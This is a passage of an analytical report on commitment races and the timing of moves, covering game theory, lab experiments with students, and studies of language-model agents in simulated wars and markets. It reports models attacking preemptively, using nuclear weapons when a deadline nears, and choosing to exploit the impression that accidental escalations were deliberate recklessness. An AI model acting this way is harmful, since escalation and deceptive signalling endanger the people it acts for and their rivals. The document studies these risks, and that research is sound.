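The Chicken payoffs from the previous section can illustrate how the risk of conflict depends on timing. Two agents want the same delivery slot. At a random moment within a window of length T, each makes a binding commitment to claim the slot, unless it has already seen the other do so. A commitment becomes visible after a lag L. If one agent sees the other's commitment before making its own, it yields and gets 0, while the other gets 2. If their chosen moments are less than L apart, both commit and each loses 10.

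One can picture the two moments as a point in a square with sides of length T. The agents avoid a collision if the moments are at least L apart, which is true in two corner triangles with a combined area of (T − L)². The probability of a collision is therefore

1 − (1 − L/T)² = 2(L/T) − (L/T)².

When the lag is a tenth of the window, this comes to 0.20 − 0.01, or 19 per cent.

| Window T, measured in lags | Chance of collision | Average payoff to each agent |
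|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 19% | −1.09 |
| 5 | 36% | −2.96 |
| 2 | 75% | −7.25 |
| 1 | 100% | −10 |

When the same agents choose at the same time and randomise, each gets an average payoff of about 0.91. They do as well in the race only if the window is at least 240 times as long as the lag. If the window is less than about 21 times as long as the lag, each agent's average payoff is below 0, and it would have done better to give up the slot from the start.

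Each agent still has a reason to hurry. Suppose the window is ten lags long and A commits at once, while B picks a random moment as before. They now collide only if B commits within the first lag, a 10 per cent chance. A's average payoff rises from −1.09 to 0.8, and B's rises slightly, to −1. But if B reasons the same way and also commits at once, they are certain to collide, and neither gets what it was racing for.

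The risk depends only on the ratio of L to T. If agents decide ten times faster and see each other's commitments ten times sooner, the risk stays the same. It rises if they decide faster but don't see each other's commitments any sooner.

### Whether capable agents would race at all

Some critics think knowledge matters more than speed in a race to commit. An agent that binds itself can no longer respond to surprises, which hurts it most if it predicts badly. The better-informed agent should therefore be able to commit safely and win. But knowledge can be a handicap. If an ignorant agent binds itself to claim the slot whatever happens, a well-informed rival that cares only about consequences will learn of this, yield, and end up with nothing.

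A second criticism is that capable agents do not need to hurry. According to the 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, when superintelligent AI systems negotiate from a distance by simulating one another, each faces no deadline until it looks at the other's commitment. It can think for as long as it likes, commit to a moderate demand and only then look.

The post also proposes graded penalties, so that slightly incompatible demands waste little. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent of a pie, each ends up with 47 per cent and 6 per cent is wasted. Larger clashes still waste far more. Two demands of 60 per cent would leave each side with 20 per cent, and two demands of two thirds would leave both with nothing.

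The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent seems to lose nothing by adding an exception to its commitment: it will still yield to any rival that committed before that rival could have known about the exception. The exception cannot encourage hasty commitments, since it does not apply to rivals that knew about it. But if many agents reason this way, rivals that commit without thinking win after all. The argument also fits purchasing and trading agents poorly, since delivery slots and auctions have fixed deadlines.

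The third reply is that a sensible agent would refuse to reward hasty commitments. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one has bound itself to demand $6. If the other considers $5 fair, it can accept with a probability just under five sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so an agent that foresees this response has no reason to race to commit.

This policy works well against an agent that foresees the refusal and wants to maximise its own gain. It works less well against an agent that sincerely holds another view of fairness, or that bound itself before it knew whom it would meet. In the computing example, A would accept B's demand for 67 hours just under three quarters of the time, so both agents would get nothing in more than a quarter of such meetings. That is much better than certain war, but still a heavy loss for two agents that each meant to be fair.

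Greater intelligence may not remove the disagreement. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) accepts that superintelligent systems will solve many tasks that look impossible to us, but argues that this may not hold for tasks that get harder as the systems become more capable. Bargaining may be one of these, because each side has to predict an opponent that has also become harder to predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk has turned to limiting the damage by changing bargaining strategies in ways that leave every party better off, whatever strategy it started with.

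All these arguments rest on thought experiments about agents far more capable than those now in use. But they suggest that the risk of conflict depends on whether an agent's demand leaves room for standards of fairness other than its own. Committing early can even help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so parties that wait to learn more may lose the chance to make them.

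### Letting the players choose when to move

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) analysed two versions of a milder contest, in which two firms each choose whether to act early or late. In one, the firms announce when they will act, then choose their actions in the announced order. In the other, a firm can act early only by committing to a specific action, without knowing whether its rival is also acting early.

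In *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006), two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 8 units and earns 64. If one chooses first, it produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36.

When the firms announce their timing first, each earns more by acting early, whatever its rival does. It earns 72 instead of 64 if the rival acts late, and 64 instead of 36 if the rival acts early. Both therefore act early and earn 64 each. Each wanted to lead and neither does, but they earn no less than in simultaneous play, because each knows before deciding how much to produce that the other is also moving early.

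Without announcements, two firms that both try to lead will each produce 12 units. The price then falls to 6, which only covers their costs, so neither makes a profit. In Hamilton and Slutsky's more plausible equilibria, one firm commits while the other waits, but the theory does not determine which firm commits. A firm choosing between committing to 12 units and waiting should commit only if it is more than 82 per cent sure that its rival will wait.

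A difference between the firms can determine which one leads. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) argues that the firm with lower costs should lead, because committing is less risky for it. Suppose one firm's cost rises from 6 to 8 a unit. If both firms then commit to their leading quantities, the high-cost firm loses 10 and the low-cost firm still earns 13. For committing to be worthwhile, the high-cost firm must be 84 per cent sure that its rival will wait, and the low-cost firm only 79 per cent sure. This gap is small, and it helps the firms coordinate only if each knows the other's costs and expects the other to reason in the same way.

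These predictions don't hold in every game. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, gives a counterexample to Hamilton and Slutsky's conditions for predicting the order of moves. Each player's payoff, as well as their best response, must move steadily in one direction as the other player's action increases.

In Chicken, when the agents announce their timing, both choose to move early, so they are back in the simultaneous game and occasionally collide. In the stag hunt, the leader and the follower do equally well, so neither has a reason to race.

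People do not follow the theory closely either. Fonseca and colleagues tested the version with announcements in an experiment where players changed partners. Even in the last ten rounds, players chose to act early only 72 per cent of the time. Followers tended to punish leaders who produced a lot, and players earned less by leading than by moving at the same time.

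## Experiments with people on turn order and reaction time

Other economists have tested theories of timing by having students play games for cash and changing only the timing, not the payoffs.

### Why a fast reply protects cooperation

A prisoner's dilemma can run for one minute, with both players free to switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. In one example, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate throughout and 4 if both defect throughout. While only one player defects, the defector earns points at a rate of 18 a minute and the other player earns nothing.

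Suppose one player defects halfway through a one-minute game, and the other replies by defecting until the end. If the reply takes 0.6 seconds, the defector gains 0.08 points before it and then loses 2.94 points. If the reply takes 30 seconds, the defector gains 4 points and loses nothing, because the game ends before the other player can reply.

Even when players can react quickly, each would like to defect just before the other does at the end of the game, and backward induction extends this reasoning to the start. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, explain why real players may not follow it that far. If the reaction lag is τ minutes, a player who cooperates until the other defects earns at most 12τ points less than it could have by predicting the defection perfectly. It misses 8τ by not defecting first and another 4τ because it earns nothing while it reacts. The total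 is 0.12 points out of about 10 with a lag of 0.6 seconds, and 1.5 points with a lag of 7.5 seconds. Fast reactions can therefore sustain cooperation if players don't mind giving up very small amounts.

Theorists who removed the reaction lag reached different conclusions. In Simon and Stinchcombe's 1989 model of continuous time, the most plausible outcome is cooperation throughout, but Bergin and MacLeod's 1993 model allows almost any outcome. Huberman and Glance found in 1993 that cooperation disappeared from a spatial prisoner's dilemma when neighbours no longer moved at the same time.

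### Cooperation in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea had each student play 32 one-minute games of this kind, with a new partner each time. In the continuous version, which 38 students played, each player saw the other's current choice on a screen that updated within 50 milliseconds. In other sessions, students could make either eight choices per game, 7.5 seconds apart, or only one. All versions had the same four sets of payoffs.

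Once play had settled down, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 per cent in continuous time, 25 per cent with eight choices and zero with one. Most pairs in continuous time began cooperating within about three seconds and continued until the last few seconds. The median reply to a defection took 0.62 seconds. Payoffs made little difference in continuous time, where the median rate of cooperation was 93 per cent with the mildest temptation to defect and 81 per cent with the strongest. With eight choices, the median ranged from 75 per cent to zero.

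To test their explanation, Friedman and Oprea ran three more sessions in which they varied the number of choices from 2 to 60, using the payoffs in the example above. They assumed that players plan their defections for times spread evenly over a final stretch of the game, and that this stretch is longer when reactions are slower. The predicted median rate of cooperation is then

1 − 18√2 τ/(10 − 4), or about 1 − 4.24τ.

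This predicts 47 per cent cooperation with eight choices and none with four. In the earlier sessions with these payoffs, the students cooperated 50 per cent of the time with eight choices, while cooperation stayed low with four. With 60 choices, they cooperated almost as much as in continuous time. The fit is close, although Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other equilibria of the same kind would give different predictions.

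The mechanism that helps two students cooperate without harming anyone can also support collusion. Friedman and Oprea give the example of a 1990s computer system that let US airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

Fast reactions seem to help less when players also have to work out what to coordinate on. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* studied groups of four students who could contribute to a shared fund either continuously for ten minutes or at ten fixed moments. Continuous time had a weaker effect than in two-player dilemmas, apparently because the groups failed to coordinate. When the players could also talk, the median player contributed everything. Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2025), in *A minimum effort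 coordination game experiment in continuous time*, found no significant difference between continuous and discrete play in a game where the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns.

### A race to enter a market

*Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) studies preemption through a game in which two players each decide when to enter a market. If both enter at the start, each earns 20 points. If both wait until 40 per cent of the game has passed, each earns 36, but if both wait longer, they earn less. A player who enters before the other earns extra at the other's expense. Calford's doctoral thesis (2016) describes the game in detail.

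If both players can react instantly, they can wait for the best moment to enter because neither can get ahead of the other, but with any delay in reacting, exact reasoning leads both to enter immediately.

The experimenters recruited 274 students, who each played 30 rounds with changing partners. The students took about half a second to react, so the experimenters varied the length of the game to make this lag more or less important. In one version they removed the lag by freezing the clock for five seconds whenever a player entered. If the other player entered during the freeze, the computer treated the two entries as simultaneous.

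| Version | Lag as a share of the game | Median entry time as a share of the game | Points for each player if both enter then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 2% | 22 |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 19% | 32 |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 33% | 35 |
| 60 seconds, clock freezes | None | 39% | 36 |

When the experimenters instead divided a 60-second game into four-second steps, with both players choosing simultaneously at each step, nearly everyone entered at the first opportunity.

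The payoffs explain why the ten-second game went so badly. A player who enters at once has the market to itself for half a second and earns 43.5 points, even if the other follows as fast as possible. That is more than the 36 points available from waiting, so rushing is the better choice even against a patient opponent. In the 60-second game, the same head start earns only 24 points, and rushing makes sense only for a player who fears the other is about to enter.

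Calford and Oprea attribute the results to this uncertainty about the other player. They calculated that entering becomes the better choice 20 per cent of the way through the 60-second game, and 31 per cent of the way through the 280-second game, for someone who thinks the other is equally likely to enter now or to wait for the best moment. The students entered at close to these times. The lag mattered only in proportion to the length of the game, much as the risk of collision in the race for a delivery slot depended on the ratio of the visibility lag to the window.

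### Letting one player go first

Continuous play lets players react sooner, but it also lets each see what the other is doing before choosing. *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) isolated the effect of seeing the other player's choice first. Each of the 540 participants played 50 repeated prisoner's dilemmas; 180 participants played with simultaneous moves and 360 with sequential moves. After each round, the game continued with a known probability of either one half or three quarters. Each player got 25 if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12.

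In theory, the order of moves doesn't affect whether cooperation can be an equilibrium in these games. But when players move simultaneously, each risks cooperating alone, so each should cooperate only if it is sure enough that its partner will too. A second mover avoids this risk by copying the first mover. If the first mover expects to be copied, it can also cooperate safely.

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | How sure a simultaneous mover must be | Effect of sequential moves on cooperation |
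|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | Cooperation never pays | Not significant, near 0 either way |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | Up by about 40 points |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | Up by about 40 points |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | Not significant |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | Not significant, near 100% either way |

These figures come from the first rounds of the last 20 games, after participants had learned how the game worked. Moving in sequence helped where cooperation was possible but risky, as one would also expect from the stag hunt.

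The benefit of sequential play depended on who the second movers were. They returned cooperation between 44 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs. In the games where defecting cost second movers the most, a small number of people made most of the defections. First movers almost never cooperated in groups where so few second movers reciprocated that cooperating lost money. Ghidoni and Suetens leave open whether sequential play would help as much if the players were unsure of the payoffs, as agents with different owners often will be.

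### Followers who refuse to follow

A leader in Chicken should get what it wants because the follower does better by yielding. Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner (2018), in *Cooperation through Coordination in Two Stages*, studied a related but milder game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 5, then enters or stays out. A player who enters alone earns their number. If both enter, each earns a third of their own number. Staying out earns nothing. Unlike in Chicken, a collision leaves both players with a small gain, so in a single round each does better by entering, whatever the other does. On average, the pair earns 2 points a round if both always enter and 3 if they take turns.

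Fixed pairs of students played 60 rounds. In one treatment (86 students), both players chose at the same time. In another (80 students), the same player always moved first. In the third (88 students), each player could act early or wait to see what the other did.

Pairs with a fixed order earned the most on average, and only they earned significantly more than pairs who moved simultaneously. Cooperative pairs used the order to avoid both entering and both staying out, but in the least cooperative pairs the second mover entered even after seeing the first mover enter. Among students who could choose their timing, the least successful pairs tended to wait and then enter regardless. These pairs earned less than the least successful pairs who moved simultaneously. Kaplan and colleagues think that the extra stage tempted some players to disguise selfish play, which their partners then punished.

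Letting people compete to lead can also cause the collisions that theorists warn of. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Huck and others on the version of Hamilton and Slutsky's game without announcements. In most pairs, both players moved early. The predicted outcome of one leader and one follower was extremely rare, and coordination failed in a quarter of cases.

Followers resist leaders in other games too. Gächter and co-authors tested the prediction that the first of two contributors to a public good will contribute nothing and leave the second to fund it. First movers did not get the predicted advantage, because second movers punished those who tried this. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) tested the prediction that early movers in contests with three or more players invest more, win more often and earn more. This advantage mostly did not appear, because later movers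 responded so aggressively.

People's resistance makes bullying them less profitable, but it also destroys value when a leader tries it anyway. A program that maximizes only its payoff in the current round would not resist this way.

### When one side is faster

In all these experiments, neither side had a built-in speed advantage, and players who could see each other's moves saw them accurately. Friedman and Oprea's model assumes that everyone has the same reaction lag. Software agents may differ in speed by a factor of thousands, and the experiments did not test the effect of such differences.

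The payoffs of the one-minute dilemma suggest that a difference in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose a program reacts instantly but its partner needs 15 seconds. If the program defects 15 seconds before the end, the partner cannot respond in time, and the program earns 12 points and the partner 7.5, instead of 10 each. The partner cannot do the same to the program, which would respond at once. Speeding up one agent therefore protects only that agent, because a player gains from betrayal only until the victim responds.

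A faster player can also gain by defecting before the end of the game. Some students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment "blitzed", defecting for an instant and returning to cooperation before their partner could react. One student earned a fraction of a penny this way and kept doing it until the partner defected too. Against a partner that takes 15 seconds to respond, each defection could last much longer and earn much more.

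The market-entry game has the same weakness. In its 60-second version, a player facing an opponent that needs three seconds to respond would earn 43.5 points by entering at once, and so would have no reason to wait. Brown and MacKay's model of a fast seller that coerces a slower one relies on a similar gap.

The results may also not carry over to equally fast agents. The students cooperated partly because they ignored very small gains or were unsure what their opponents would do. Two agents that calculate exactly, and expect each other to do so, might defect or enter at the start even with a lag of a microsecond.

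Players in these games earned money gradually, so the gain from acting first also shrank as the lag got shorter. *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, Calford's blog post about the market-entry experiment, suggests that models without any lag should describe high-frequency trading well, because traders react in a fraction of a second. But faster reactions don't weaken the incentive to race if the first order to arrive takes the whole prize, because being a microsecond ahead is then worth as much as being a minute ahead.

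## Language-model agents in simulated crises

A player who reacted too late in the laboratory games lost some points and kept playing, but in a military crisis the first attack may end the contest. Several researchers have tested how language models, the text-writing systems behind most current AI agents, behave under that threat. The models play rival states, or players with no backstory, that can attack each other, and they write down reasons for their choices. Those reasons may not reflect what produced a choice, but they show which arguments a model gives before it attacks.

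### An attack-or-wait game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced a crisis to almost nothing. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and neither sees the other's choice first. The game ends after any period in which someone attacks. The prompt gives no numbers, only a ranking of outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
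2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

Fearon's gunslingers rank their outcomes in the same way, and there too an attack ends the game.

Chupilkin ran the game with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google, each playing against copies of itself. In the baseline, the agents did not know how many periods there would be, although the program stopped every game after ten. Three other versions each made one change to the baseline: adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320. The table gives the share of games that ended in war.

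| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

The models differ enormously in the baseline, yet a third agent made war more likely for all four, and a known end made it certain. The wars also differed in form:

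| Version | Wars in 80 games | Began in the first period | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 51 | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 14 | 51 |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 28 | 52 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 | 7 |

Nearly all the baseline wars began before either agent had seen the other act, so they depended entirely on what a model expected from an opponent it knew nothing about. GPT-5 argued in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the logic of preemption. Sonnet waited through the first period to see whether the two agents could establish a pattern of restraint.

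Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the private explanations in the baseline as precautionary or preemptive, and 34 per cent in the version with three agents. These figures probably understate how often such reasoning decided a game, because a peaceful game ran for ten periods and so produced ten times as many explanations as one that ended in war in the first period.

Chupilkin reports that each message went into a shared log that the agents read in later periods, so a message sent in the first period could not affect the other agent's first choice. Yet wars in the first period fell from 51 to 33 when the agents could send messages. Either the prospect of talking or the changed wording of the prompt must have caused the drop. Weber and colleagues found something similar in people, who responded to the order of moves even when it gave them no information.

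Messages also cut the number of agents that attacked by almost half, from 79 to 41, but cut the number of wars by only a third, because a single attacker is enough to start a war. Mutual attacks, the clear cases of conflict, dropped from 27 to 7. In most of the remaining wars, one agent attacked another that was holding back, so the victim bore the whole loss.

In some games, GPT-5 proposed that an agent wishing to end the peace should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead. If followed, this rule would prevent surprise attacks. But nothing bound the agents to it, and an agent that meant to attack would be worse off complying, because the other would then attack too. The other models rarely proposed procedural rules, and GPT-5 still went to war in 18 of its 20 games with messages.

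When the models knew when the game would end, several used backward induction to conclude that they should attack from the start. Three quarters of these games ended in the first period. The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment also knew when their games would end, but most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. This does not necessarily mean that the models were more aggressive, because a student could respond to a defection in under a second, while the victim of an attack in the models' games could not respond at all.

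The baseline is hard to judge because the prompt doesn't give numerical payoffs. If attacking alone is worth 5 and each peaceful period is worth 3, two peaceful periods are worth more than a successful surprise attack. If attacking alone is worth 50, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but it takes 17 peaceful periods to exceed the value of the attack. Without these numbers, theory can't be used to determine whether a sensible agent should attack, and Sonnet and GPT-5 may have differed partly because they assumed different payoffs.

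### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000, with the first actual use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

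Both sides chose an announcement and an action at the same time, and each learned the other's choices only after the turn. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a lead of five points won the game. These rules reward the side that escalates further, which affects how the models' behavior should be interpreted.

Payne chose simultaneous moves because leaders in a crisis have to anticipate each other. He argues that sequential moves would reduce the crisis to simple backward induction, but that is true only if each side knows how the other will respond. In the game of Chicken with occasional stubborn followers, the first mover did not know this. Payne's models often misjudged their opponents, so they would still have faced plenty of uncertainty if they had moved in turn.

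In nine games the scenario set no deadline, and in twelve it set one of between 12 and 20 turns. The results against other models changed sharply:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in games without deadlines to 75 per cent in games with them. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and a final warning before destroying them). Claude's median was around 850 in both conditions. The number of games is small, but if deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with deadlines.

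In one example of the reversal, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff and needed 5 to win. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and then won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

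These deadlines were set in turns, and a model could take as long as it needed over each choice, so the result concerns the number of moves remaining, not latency. The models in the games without deadlines also knew that play would stop after 40 turns, so a known end did not by itself produce the immediate collapse that Chupilkin observed. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

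Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines involved an alliance under test and a rising power challenging a declining one, while those with deadlines involved the mineral deposits, a standoff, a threat to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. In the nuclear attack scenario, each side reads in its briefing that its opponent may launch within hours and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. This would create the reciprocal fear Schelling described even without a deadline.

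*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that such wording matters. It asked eight models for advice in 76 escalation scenarios. Three of the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when added sentences described the state's survival as in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the deadline made the difference. His best evidence is the contest for minerals, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons although nobody's survival was at stake. But that scenario also gave everything to whichever side held more territory on the last turn, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of that rule. Payne also mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 faced the expected nuclear attack without an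 enforced deadline and chose to de-escalate. Those rounds would strengthen his case considerably, but the tournament's list of games without deadlines does not include the expected-attack scenario.

### Accidents and the aggressor's advantage

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action up to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. At 10 per cent a turn, the chance of at least one accident in ten such turns is 65 per cent. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

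Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came about this way. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game in which it expected a nuclear attack. In the same scenario, Claude ordered its forces back to their starting positions, citing uncertain intelligence, and later won.

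When an action was an accident, the program told only the side that had taken it. The models could have explained this to their opponents and were prompted to consider it, but none did. Some planned to exploit the impression of recklessness instead. Their opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. A commitment to report accidents would help only if the other side could check the reports, since a deliberate attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident.

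The section on first-mover advantage in Payne's appendix reports how often the aggressor won, which does not measure the effect of moving first because both states chose simultaneously on every turn. One state had the role of aggressor in every game, and it won 10 of the 18 games between different models. This is weak evidence that aggressors have an advantage, because a fair coin tossed 18 times would come up heads at least 10 times about 41 per cent of the time. The aggressor also had a different leader, a larger nuclear arsenal and a smaller army than the defender, which could also have affected the results.

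### How far escalation depends on the set-up

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five earlier language models in simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions by citing the advantages of a first strike. The newer models in Payne's study used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but the rules of the two studies differ too much for this to show a trend.

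A simpler change, letting the AI players set their own aims, can make the escalation disappear. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. Players who set their own aims avoided war, even after the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons when the designers instead told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

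League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause more escalation than any disposition of the models does. They cannot say which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu. Their suspicion also applies to Payne's deadlines, since telling a model to hold more territory by turn 15 gives it a goal as well as a time limit.

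When players describe their moves freely, an adjudicator has to decide what each move achieved. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that when the adjudicator is a language model, its wording determines both what the players attempt and what then happens in the simulated world. The adjudicator can then cause an escalation that the players did not choose. Chupilkin and Payne avoided this by settling outcomes with fixed rules.

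Repeating the same question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues gave every prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Each answer was a single piece of advice, and the models had no opponent. In a game of twenty turns, each choice changes what the other side sees next, so small random differences have many chances to grow.

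### The missing comparison

Chupilkin varied the number of agents, whether they knew when the simulation would end, and whether they could talk to each other. Payne compared crises with and without deadlines. In both studies, the agents always moved simultaneously. No study published in 2026 appears to have run the same crisis with both simultaneous and sequential moves, so the evidence on crises does not yet show whether the order of moves makes language models more or less likely to fight.

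The nearest test, *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025), compares how often models win ordinary competitive games when they move first and when they move second. For most models, the difference was within about five percentage points. But Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13 points higher when it moved first, while ChatGPT-4o's was 22 points higher and Qwen-Max's 17 points higher when they moved second. A model's skill can therefore depend on whether it moves first or second. But because one player's win in these games is the other's loss, win rates cannot show whether changing the order of moves would save both sides from a loss.

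Payne's results give one reason to doubt that a visible first move would calm a crisis between such models. After the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a leader should press its claim only if fewer than one in six followers will refuse to yield. However, under Payne's rules, whoever backed down lost territory and there was no reward for a settlement, so the models might yield more often in a game that made yielding worthwhile.

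An experiment to isolate order would keep the story, payoffs, number of turns and models the same, and change only what the agents know when they choose. It needs at least four versions:

- **Simultaneous.** Neither agent sees the other's current move.
- **Visible first move.** One agent chooses, and the other sees the choice before responding.
- **Hidden first move.** One agent chooses first and the other knows this, but cannot see the choice.
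- **Free timing.** Either agent may act early or wait.

The hidden version gives the agents the same information as the simultaneous one, so any difference between the two must come from how the order of moves is described. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) suggests that this description may matter. It compares simultaneous and sequential versions of the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The overall distribution of claims did not differ significantly between versions, but in the sequential version first movers claimed less than second movers, with averages of 5.57 and 6.14.

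Each model should also move first in some runs and second in others, and so should the stronger state. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) gives a two-agent example in which swapping the leader and the follower changes the equilibrium even though the payoffs stay the same. It warns that researchers may blame a model for a poor result caused by the order they imposed.

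The designers must also decide how an attack affects the other side's ability to respond. The theoretical predictions depend on this rule and on the payoffs. The table compares illustrative payoffs that follow the gunslingers' ranking with the numbers from Schelling's model of surprise attack. In both cases, the agents play once and know each other's payoffs.

| Payoffs for attacking alone, peace, mutual attack and being attacked alone | Simultaneous | Visible attack, follower can still respond | Visible attack disarms the follower |
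|---|---|---|---|
| Gunslingers: 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both attack | Both attack | The leader attacks alone |
| Schelling: 0.5, 1, 0, −0.5 | Both hold back or both attack | Both hold back | Both hold back |

When agents attack only out of fear, as in the stag hunt, letting one move first where the other can see it should prevent war. But if each would gain from a surprise attack, restraint in a single encounter only invites an attack. Repeated encounters might change that, as sequential moves helped people cooperate in some of Ghidoni and Suetens's repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It is an open question whether GPT-5 would respond the same way.

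The experimenters should run every version with and without a known last turn. When agents move in sequence, the one that moves last on the final turn can strike without fear of a response. Sequential moves could therefore protect one side in the middle of a crisis but expose it at the end. If Claude had moved second in the 12-turn standoff, it could have answered GPT-5.2's threat in the same turn. But if GPT-5.2 had moved second on the final turn, Claude would have had no chance to respond.

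All this requires far more games than either study ran for each model. Researchers would need about 170 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the war rate from 65 to 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 20 games of each, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 40 percentage points or more. They should also count mutual attacks, one-sided attacks and concessions under threat separately, to distinguish peace from coercion.

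## Language-model agents in marketplaces, negotiations and real-time games

In the crisis games, the models chose simultaneously and could take as long as they liked. An agent that shops or negotiates for its owner may have to act quickly. If it answers late, a competitor may already have made the sale, or the situation may have changed. Several experiments with language models vary how fast the agents respond or which of them speaks first. Most measure who gains from good timing, and few test for conflict.

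### Replying first in a marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how agents would trade if buyers and sellers both used them. An assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent for each business. The assistant searches a directory, asks businesses about their goods, receives priced proposals and pays for one. Agents send messages and collect replies whenever they are ready, not in shared rounds.

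The customers want meals from Mexican restaurants or work from contractors, and a purchase has value only if it meets every requirement. If a meal is worth $20 to a customer and the assistant buys it for $9, the customer gains $11. But if the restaurant lacks the parking that the customer asked for, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses the $9.

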